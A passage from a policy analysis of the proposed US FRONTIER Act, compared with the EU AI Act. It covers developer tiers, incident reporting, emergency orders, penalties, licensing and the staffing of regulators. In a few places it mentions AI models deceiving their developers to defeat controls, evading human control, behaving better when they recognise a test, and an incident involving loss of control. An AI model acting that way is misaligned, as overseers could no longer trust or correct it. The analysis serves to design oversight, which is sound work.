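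### The tiers, with three invented developers

The bill sorts frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A "large" developer has both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A "very large" one has both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

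| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer only | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report when it releases a model |
| B | $400 million | $3 billion | Large | A's duties, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and reports on internal use |
| C | $25 billion | $30 billion | Very large | B's duties, plus continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

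Company A has spent twice the amount required for the "large" tier, but it falls outside that tier because it has sold almost nothing. A research company with rich investors and no product would be in this position. If A never releases its model, it doesn't have to publish the report either, because only a release triggers that duty. Yet such a company can devote all its computing power to internal research, where a loss of control might begin.

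Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill's June draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither A nor B would have met that threshold. The July bill cut the revenue threshold by 90% and added the spending condition.

Congress could cover A by dropping the revenue condition from the "large" tier. This probably wouldn't burden a university or a small start-up, because neither spends $1 billion on AI. Dropping it from the "very large" tier as well would require any company that spent $10 billion to hire an IVO, even before it had a product. That also seems reasonable, since danger depends more on what a company builds than on what it sells. The main objection is the cost of an assessment, which would be small for a company with $10 billion to spend.

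### What developers must do

The two laws concern different harms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The EU's "systemic risk" is much broader and includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

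A narrow definition helps companies know their duties and courts enforce them, but it leaves gaps. If a model carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Providers of systemic-risk models test them and reduce the risks (Article 55) |
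| Information at release | Public report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments | Technical documentation; public summary of training content (Article 53) |
| Companies that build on the model | No separate duty to inform them | Documentation of its abilities and limits (Article 53) |
| Copyright | Not covered | A policy for obeying EU copyright law (Article 53) |
| Security | The framework must explain how the developer protects the model from theft | Adequate protection for the model and its hardware (Article 55) |
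| Incidents | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay" (Article 55) |
| Internal use | Large developers send a risk summary every three months | Largely outside the rules |

The American bill is strongest in the last row. Under a recital of the EU Act, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A law limited to products on sale could miss a case like the attack on Hugging Face.

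The July bill has no specific duty to keep a model contained during testing. Its security clause aims to stop outsiders from stealing or altering a model, but does little to stop the model from reaching outside systems. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for containment language and for a committee session in September to amend the bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

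Under the bill, a developer must also follow its own framework, and failing to do so is a violation. But it can weaken the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. How much protection the framework gives would therefore depend on the minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

### Deciding which incidents to report

The Hugging Face attack would probably not have caused enough damage to count as a catastrophe under the bill. It would probably have counted as a critical safety incident, because that category includes "loss of control", though the bill doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report the attack, starting when it had enough evidence to reasonably believe that its own model was involved. Until then, neither OpenAI nor the regulator would have known there was anything to report.

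The other kinds of critical safety incident are unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls. The bill exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have to report more incidents than one that hardly tested them.

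Moran's bill allows developers seven days to report but covers more, including evidence that a model could speed up the creation of more powerful AI, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

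A short deadline gives the regulator time to act, but the first report will often be wrong. Moran's bill therefore lets companies file an initial report and add to it later, and the FRONTIER Act also allows amendments. Under either approach, the law should not penalise a company for an honest mistake in its first report, or its lawyers will advise it to wait until just before the deadline.

### What the regulator may demand

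Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can require online access to the model or access to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

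The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no comparable right to test a model. She would receive incident reports, the IVO's reports and supporting material, and unredacted copies of documents that a developer had published in redacted form. She could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praising the bill's auditing provisions as strong. At Company C, an IVO with full access might well learn more than a few officials could.

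The arrangement does not work for A and B, which do not need an IVO. The government could order A to stop using a dangerous model but would have no right to examine the model first. It would have to rely on voluntary testing, A's own incident reports or an employee willing to speak up.

The July bill does little for that employee. Any member of the public can use its incident-reporting channel, despite ARI's complaint that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, but the bill does not protect them from dismissal. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft, called the Great American AI Act, protected whistleblowers across the industry, and recommends restoring that section.

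Access powers also need an office to exercise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in one line of the definitions. Yet that office would write most of the rules. A better draft would give the office its own section and add a power like the one in Article 92, covering every frontier developer. Developers would know that officials could use this power, even if they might seldom do so.

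### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section would apply to every frontier developer, including Company A. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that stops a model from running without human supervision but leaves ordinary customers' access unchanged.

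The full procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary decision that the risk exists, but must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding with the facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for judging the risk, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results.

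| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

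An early request can shorten the first stage. If the developer asks on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 31, the provisional order expires on day 38 unless a final order replaces it. If the Secretary misses the deadline, Commerce can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A suspension could continue indefinitely, but each renewal of a final order lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding.

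At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and disclose the information it relied on. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also decides the outcome. The developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The court can cancel the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

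A company would have to wait 45 days for a judge to review a suspension. If Company C earned $11 million a day from one model, a mistaken suspension could cost it $495 million in that time, and the bill offers no compensation. The argument for the delay is that a judge who hasn't seen the evidence might otherwise lift the order within hours, while the danger remained. Congress could better protect both the company and the public by letting the court review an order after about 10 days, with the government's technical evidence under seal.

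The bill's definition of "imminent risk" also needs work. In ordinary English, a risk is imminent when the harm is about to happen. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of a catastrophic risk requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that a model which might help someone make a weapon next year presents such a risk today. The developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more. Since no court can normally settle the point for the first 45 days, Congress should say how soon and how likely the harm must be.

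Section 8 would still have been an improvement on the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, because the government would have had to explain the risk, describe any available fix and state what would end the restriction. The bill also makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still send a similar letter by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign military intelligence.

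A suspension order has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights. The order covers modified copies and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's output. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

The rival AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That duty would complement Section 8, because an order to stop is useless if the developer can't carry it out. But Congress could not pass both bills as they stand,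 because the FRONTIER Act overrides any other emergency power over imminent catastrophic risks unless the other law expressly refers to Section 8.

### Corrective orders and Trahan's revision

Many serious problems are not emergencies. If an IVO found that Company C's monitoring would miss half of the attempts to misuse its model, the July bill would give the government no clear power to order a fix. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a court might find that this phrase does not grant that power.

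A corrective order would fill the gap, and Article 93 of the EU Act provides something close to one. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The danger does not have to be imminent, and the Act sets no expiry date for these orders. However, the Office may need weeks or months for the evaluation, and the power to restrict sales does not extend to stopping a model in training.

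Trahan published a section-by-section summary of her updated bill on 19 November, with the text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The best-documented change, to preemption, would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the bill's text by 29 November, so the terms of a corrective-order power and any new incident-reporting duties still need to be checked against it.

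The wording will matter most for corrective orders. A useful clause would name the official who can issue an order, set a deadline for the fix and a daily penalty for missing it, and let the developer propose an equally effective alternative. It should also cover developers without an IVO and let a court review the order promptly, since there is no emergency to justify a delay. For incident reporting, the new text should define "loss of control" and state whether a near miss counts.

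### Can anyone apply the benefit test?

The cost-benefit test that IVOs would apply would probably govern corrective orders too. Some balancing is hard to avoid, because a law that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can usually observe both in a trial with hundreds or thousands of patients, whereas the worst harms a frontier model could cause may never have happened.

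The bill doesn't explain how to compare money with lives. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that price, an event that killed one million people would cost $13 trillion. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits would pass only if the chance of the event were below

50 billion ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.38%.

Even that is difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that failures occur below a given rate, a tester needs a number of independent trials equal to roughly three divided by that rate, with no failures. Here this means about 780 trials that resemble real use. If the event could kill all eight billion people, the chance would have to be below about one in two million, which would take more than six million trials to show. Even a perfect record would be misleading if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

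A model can also pass the test while posing avoidable danger. Suppose a model has $40 billion of expected benefits and $6 billion of expected damage. A month of extra work would cost $1 billion and cut the expected damage to $2 billion. The work would be worthwhile, but the model passes without it. A better rule would require each safeguard that reduces expected damage by more than it costs. An assessor would still need estimates, but only of how much each safeguard reduces expected damage, which is easier to test than the total risk of a catastrophe.

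An IVO could apply the bill's test at the extremes. If a company left the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon on an unprotected server, the IVO would not need an exact probability to find that the test was not met. In the many cases between the extremes, two honest verifiers could reach opposite, defensible answers. Congress could keep the comparison of benefits and risks as the law's purpose and have the Under Secretary turn it into specific conditions, such as how well a model's safeguards must resist expert attackers.

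### What a breach costs

Article 101 of the EU Act caps fines for GPAI providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for providers with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

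The FRONTIER Act instead caps penalties at $1 million per violation for most duties and $10 million for breaching an emergency order, and counts each day of a violation as a new violation. The table applies both laws to the three invented companies, treating one euro as one dollar.

| Company | Latest annual revenue | EU maximum | US maximum, one ordinary violation for 30 days | US maximum, emergency order ignored for 30 days |
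|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $15 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| B | $200 million | $15 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| C | $12 billion | $360 million | $30 million | $300 million |

For Company C, an ordinary violation would have to last 360 days before the maximum American penalty matched the European one. If the company ignored an emergency order, the two would match after 36 days. Penalties for several violations at once would add up faster, and a judge could always impose less than the maximum.

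A daily penalty gives a company a reason to fix a continuing problem quickly, but it deters short breaches less. A false statement corrected after two days would cost at most $2 million. The European penalty, set as a percentage of turnover, can deter the largest companies even from a brief breach. A legislator could combine the two, with a maximum based on turnover for serious single violations and a daily penalty that runs until the company complies.

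Even a fine of $10 million a day may not be enough to deter Company C. It takes in about $33 million a day, so a model that brings in a third of its revenue earns $11 million a day. If fines were the only sanction, C could ignore an emergency order and still take in more than it paid. Under the July bill, a court must also order a violator to comply, and a person who wilfully breaks an emergency order faces up to 10 years in prison. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent for an executive.

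The specific penalty for a large developer that fails to register looks too small. It is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Such a company has spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it could treat the penalty as a fee for staying off the public list.

### Requiring permission in advance

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may go ahead unless the government stops it, whereas under licensing it must wait for the government's approval. The difference matters most when a mistake can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights. Licensing also requires the developer to show that the model is acceptable. The developer has most of the evidence, which makes this requirement fairer.

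The main American licensing proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as modelled on the supervision of national banks. Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

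Letting Congress decide on charters would make each one political. A company with influential friends might get a charter despite poor safeguards, and a careful company could lose its charter over an unrelated dispute. The plan also bans companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and requires a union representative on each board. Whatever their merits, these provisions would lead more people to oppose a safety bill. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so its scope is unclear.

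Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November is closer to a safety licence for models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. The government could block models it judged unsafe after independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

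The waiting period would address a danger that a licence for public release would miss, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. If a developer took 120 days to build each generation and a 90-day wait were added in full, it would produce about 1.7 generations a year instead of three. In practice, the developer could do other work during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. The regulator would also need access to the company's internal work to check compliance.

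Company proposals vary a good deal, even from one company. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked Anthropic draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei was proposing a power to block models. OpenAI's June blueprint would make testing before release compulsory but would not let the tester block a model, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Legislators should therefore look past slogans and compare the clauses each company is willing to put in writing.

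At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. A ban would avoid the need to judge each model, but the law would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a developer to know when to stop.

The states' experience suggests that licensing would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Its analysis ends in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so it may understate what legislators would now accept. A limited licence would be easier to justify than a general one. Congress could require permission only for the most capable models, and only before a company publishes their weights or gives them substantial control over AI research. A deadline for the government to respond would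 prevent endless delay, but if silence counted as approval, an understaffed regulator would end up approving models it had not examined.

### What lapses when this Congress ends

Tam's *United States* reports that none of these federal proposals had become law by late November. They also differ greatly in standing, since some are bills that a committee can amend and a chamber can pass, while others are outlines or company blueprints that commit nobody to anything.

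| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | When this Congress ends |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill | Lapses |
| Trahan's revision | Published summary; full text pending | Needs introduction in the new Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Lapses |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Lapses |
| Warner's testing proposal | Senate text; introduction unconfirmed | Lapses if introduced |
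| Casar and Sanders's ban | Bill, according to Casar; introduction unconfirmed | Lapses if introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline from members of both parties | No formal status to lose |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not introduced | No formal status to lose |
| Amodei's outline and OpenAI's blueprint | Company advocacy | No formal status to lose |

The SAFE AI Act has the least detail of the congressional proposals, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it an outline. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published it on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's summary. Celeste Maloy is a Republican, which matters because any bill will need Republican votes in the Senate. Until the sponsors publish legal text, it will be unclear which developers the Act would cover or what penalties they would face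 for a breach.

The current U.S. Congress is due to adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), and its term ends on 3 January 2027. Bills still pending then lapse, even if one chamber has passed them. An earlier bill to create an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models lapsed this way in January 2025. A reintroduced bill gets a new number and must start again in committee.

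## Estimating and building the staff, budget and technical access

A statute can grant strong powers and still leave officials unable to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, and assesses a rule's legal force separately from the resources behind it. For frontier AI, resources lag well behind legal force. The EU's AI Office has the powers but perhaps a quarter of the specialists that one outside researcher thinks it needs. The main American bill would create a regulator without authorising any money for it.

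### What the work requires

| Resource | What the regulator uses it for | Why it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Testing models and judging developers' own tests | Developers want the same people and pay them more |
| Lawyers and investigators | Writing rules, interviewing company staff, preparing cases | Few of them understand the technology |
| Security-cleared staff | Tests that involve weapons or classified cyber tools | Clearances take months, and many AI specialists are foreign citizens |
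| Computing power | Running models and repeating developers' tests | Advanced chips are expensive, and other users compete for public machines |
| Secure facilities | Handling unreleased models and dangerous results | Few sites have both the security and the chips |
| Access before release | Finding a danger while the developer can still fix it | The developer controls the model |

Evaluators' work is growing because companies now sell agents that take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), said that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way, an evaluator has to look at every step. If a test had 500 runs of 200 steps each and a person needed ten seconds per step,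 reading the whole record would take about 278 hours. Software can flag suspicious runs, but someone still has to check that it isn't missing the worst ones.

Evaluators also have to invent many of the tests. Khan noted in June that the evaluation methods, the measures of loss of control and the pool of certified assessors did not yet exist, and expected them to take years to build.

Regulators also need staff with investigative skills. The Associated Press reported in July that the European Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Assessing a tip from inside a safety team may require a lawyer, an experienced interviewer and an engineer who can tell whether the allegation makes technical sense.

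### Public and private pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional staff in the US government, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. Frontier developers were then advertising base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, plus shares. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what developers pay. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report on the EU's AI Office, blames the office's slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay levels.

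Some people will accept less money to do public work, especially if they can test every company's models instead of one company's. The British institute has recruited staff from leading developers on that basis. Keeping them is probably harder, because two years of testing unreleased models makes an evaluator more valuable to a developer.

Security clearance adds a delay that money can't easily remove. The US government has recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance often takes six months or more. If the clearance process starts when the candidate accepts the job, the new evaluator may wait nine months to see a classified result. Trump's June order avoided some of this delay by giving the classified tests to agencies that already have cleared staff. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the NSA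 and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, share the work. These agencies can begin sooner than a new regulator could, but their experts have other duties.

### Getting access to an unreleased model

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. A car regulator can buy cars from a dealer, but an AI regulator needs a legal right of access or the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

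There are three main ways to provide access:

- **An online connection to the developer's computers.** This is cheap and needs few chips, but the developer may be able to watch the tests. The regulator sees only the model's answers unless the developer also shares activity logs and switches off the safeguards that hide dangerous abilities.
- **A visit to the developer's premises.** The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its annual compliance auditors to work on site, and to limit their note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes away will find it hard to check the analysis with colleagues.
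- **A copy of the model in a government facility.** Evaluators can retrain the copy to see what a thief could do with it, and the developer can't watch. The government then needs its own chips and must defend the copy against foreign intelligence services.

Regulators probably need only online access to most models, with logs and the safeguards off. Every extra copy of a model's weights is another one that could be stolen, so a government copy makes sense only for the few models whose weights a determined attacker could turn into a weapon.

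Computing is a fairly small cost if the regulator tests models and doesn't train them. For example, running 64 advanced chips for two weeks provides 21,504 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $65,000 per model, or $2.6 million for 40 models a year. The regulator also needs guaranteed access to the chips. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's place in a published ranking doesn't show whether it suits AI work or who may use it. Japan's ABCI 3.0, their example of a large public machine, has 6,128 advanced chips. A government with such a machine could give its evaluators priority on 64 chips, about 1% of the total, without much harm to other users.

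### Reconciling the staffing figures for the EU

Several numbers are in circulation for the AI Office, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 145 | The whole Office | An unnamed Commission official, in Dagens PS |
| 36 | The evaluation unit | Stan |
| About 35 | People supervising the most capable models | The AI researcher Théophile Touzet, in Dagens PS |
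| Over 150 | People needed to supervise those models | Touzet, in Dagens PS |
| 38 | Additional people, announced on 31 July | Associated Press |

The second and third figures almost certainly describe the same group, since Touzet's is an approximation. The estimate of 150 should be compared with the 35, because most of the Office's 145 people do other work, such as promoting innovation. Comparing it with the whole Office would wrongly suggest that the shortage was nearly over.

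It is unclear whether the 145 already include the 38 or the total has risen to about 183. The Associated Press describes the 38 as a new team that will monitor AI companies. That sounds like the evaluation unit itself, and 38 is close enough to 36 to suggest they may be the same people. If they are, the Office still has about a quarter of Touzet's minimum. If all 38 are new and all work on the most capable models, it has 74, or about half of it. Neither article cites an official breakdown by unit. The Commission could easily settle the matter by publishing one.

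Touzet's 150 is one researcher's judgement, so it deserves some caution. But the shortage would be serious even if the right number were 80.

### What the American and British budgets buy

The $10 million a year for CAISI, the US testing centre, comes from the fiscal 2026 spending package. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as "up to $10 million", so the centre may receive less. The full amount would be about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion in the same package for NIST, the centre's parent agency. The package also reserved at least $55 million for NIST's research on measuring AI, some of which may help the centre indirectly.

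The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for the AI Security Institute. This roughly agrees with the institute's own 2025 figure of £66 million a year, or $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

These budgets are easier to compare as numbers of people. The table assumes that an employee costs either $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, or $500,000 if the government tries to bring salaries closer to those in the private sector. It sets aside no money for computing or secure buildings.

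| Annual budget | Staff at $300,000 each | Staff at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million: CAISSI now | 33 | 20 |
| $20 million: authorised by H.R. 9363 | 66 | 40 |
| $80 million: the UK institute, by implication | 266 | 160 |
| $100 million: authorised by the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft | 333 | 200 |

If CAISSI paid the $2.6 million computing bill from the earlier illustration, the rest of its $10 million would cover only 24 people at the lower cost per person. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this because a respected government test reassures customers and the centre can't punish anyone for failing.

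The House Science Committee has approved the bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another clause in the committee's text would let the Commerce Secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department, with more powers and a different budget. The study is optional, so a Secretary who wanted to keep the centre small could skip it.

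### How far 36 evaluators go

A rough calculation shows what a team the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit could do. Suppose each of 36 people works 1,600 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, and developers make 40 major releases a year. Then

36 × 1,600 ÷ 40 = 1,440 hours per release,

if the team does nothing else. That is nine people working full time for four weeks, which sounds respectable. But the team will also have to investigate incidents, meet companies, advise lawyers and design new tests. The other rows of the table allow for this.

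| Staff | Time spent on release reviews | Releases a year | Hours per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100% | 40 | 1,440 |
| 36 | 60% | 40 | 864 |
| 36 | 60% | 80 | 432 |
| 74 | 60% | 40 | 1,776 |
| 150 | 60% | 40 | 3,600 |

The number of releases to review depends heavily on the law's wording. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report whenever a developer substantially changes how it offers a model, for example by publishing its weights or letting customers retrain it. A regulator that reviewed every such change might easily face 80 cases instead of 40. With 60% of its time available, the team of 36 would then have fewer than three people to spend four weeks on each case.

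The last row shows one possible basis for Touzet's estimate. If a proper review takes 3,600 hours and staff spend 60% of their time on reviews, 40 releases require 150 people. If 1,500 hours is enough, they require about 63. The disagreement is therefore about how thorough a review should be, and the AI Office could reduce it by publishing how many hours its first evaluations took.

The average workload also understates how much work staff would have in busy months. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days. With 40 releases spread evenly over the year, about three reviews would be under way at any time. But competing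 companies tend to release models close together. If eight developers submitted models in the same month, a team of 36 working on nothing else would have about 590 staff hours for each model instead of 1,440, so models that arrive in the busiest month might be examined the least. Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

A small team should therefore not divide its time equally among releases. If it spent 60% of its time on reviews, it could give 2,500 hours to each of the ten releases that add the most dangerous abilities and about 320 hours to each of the other 30. Choosing the ten is both a policy decision and a technical one. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist spending all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control,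 because it should not set its priorities by the headlines. She has a point, since the EU law also covers risks to fundamental rights. But with only 36 people, assigning an evaluator to discrimination leaves one fewer for biological weapons, so the Office would do better to publish how it divides its staff than to claim that it covers everything.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

The July text of the FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its definitions and then gives her a heavy timetable. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, she would have to issue:

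1. minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
2. rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, the private assessors;
3. criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

By the same date, she would have to open two confidential reporting systems, one for critical safety incidents and one for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk. She would then have to review every report developers sent through them, license the IVOs, keep a public register of developers and report to Congress every year.

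The bill includes no appropriation for any of this, no section establishing the office, and no special power to hire or pay technical experts. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan covers all nine sections of the bill and mentions none of the three. The Under Secretary would collect fees from large developers, but only enough to cover the cost of the register.

The 180-day deadline would be difficult even for an established agency. American regulators normally publish a draft rule, take public comments, answer the important ones and issue the final version. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft and up to 90 more to review the final rule. With a common comment period of 60 days, these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. The White House could move faster, but a new Under Secretary would spend part of the 180 days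 finding lawyers to write the drafts. The rival AI Kill Switch Act gives the Homeland Security Department only 90 days for its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A delay would matter most for the licensing rules. Very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence is issued, so if those rules are six months late, independent assessment will probably start six months late too.

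The office may be able to operate despite this omission. Congress can fund an office it has never formally authorised, as it does with CAISSI, and the Commerce Secretary could lend staff from other parts of the department. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which saves time. Because private IVOs would do most of the testing, the office could be smaller than the one Touzet recommends for the EU.

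It would still need far more than nothing. Here is an invented minimum:

| Job | Staff |
|---|---|
| Three rule-writing teams of eight | 24 |
| Two people on duty day and night for incident reports | 11 |
| Licensing and supervising IVOs | 8 |
| Reading about 110 routine reports a year, at 40 hours each | 3 |
| Total | 46 |

The second row requires more staff than it appears to, because a year has 8,760 hours and filling one position around the clock takes five or six people. At $300,000 each, the 46 staff would cost about $13.8 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole budget. The 46 don't include evaluators to repeat an IVO's tests, whom the Under Secretary would need to judge how good the IVO is.

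### How the money disappeared

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), would give most of this work to the existing testing centre and provide for it much better. It has a subtitle for the centre, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The draft would also let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

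Committee boundaries probably explain part of the change. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the 269-page draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Bills on research and technology programmes went to the Science Committee, along with the testing centre, and the regulator's safety duties went to Energy and Commerce.

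Obernolte suggested in September that the pieces could come back together in one bill for a vote in December. That bill would still give the Under Secretary no money unless its drafters added some, because the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is for a testing centre whose director is not allowed to regulate anyone.

Trahan's November revision, as reported so far, adds to the work without adding to the means. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones. Accounts of her published summary, such as Broadband Breakfast's, mention no appropriation, hiring power or wider fees, though the full text may add them. Anyone checking that text should look for:

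- a section that establishes the office and defines its duties;
- an authorised sum for each year;
- authority to hire technical staff directly and pay them more;
- fees or a levy that cover supervision as well as the register;
- deadlines that start when the Under Secretary takes office instead of when the president signs the bill.

The last change costs nothing. If the appointment took four months, a deadline of 180 days from signature would leave the new Under Secretary about 60 days to meet it.

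### What nuclear regulation suggests

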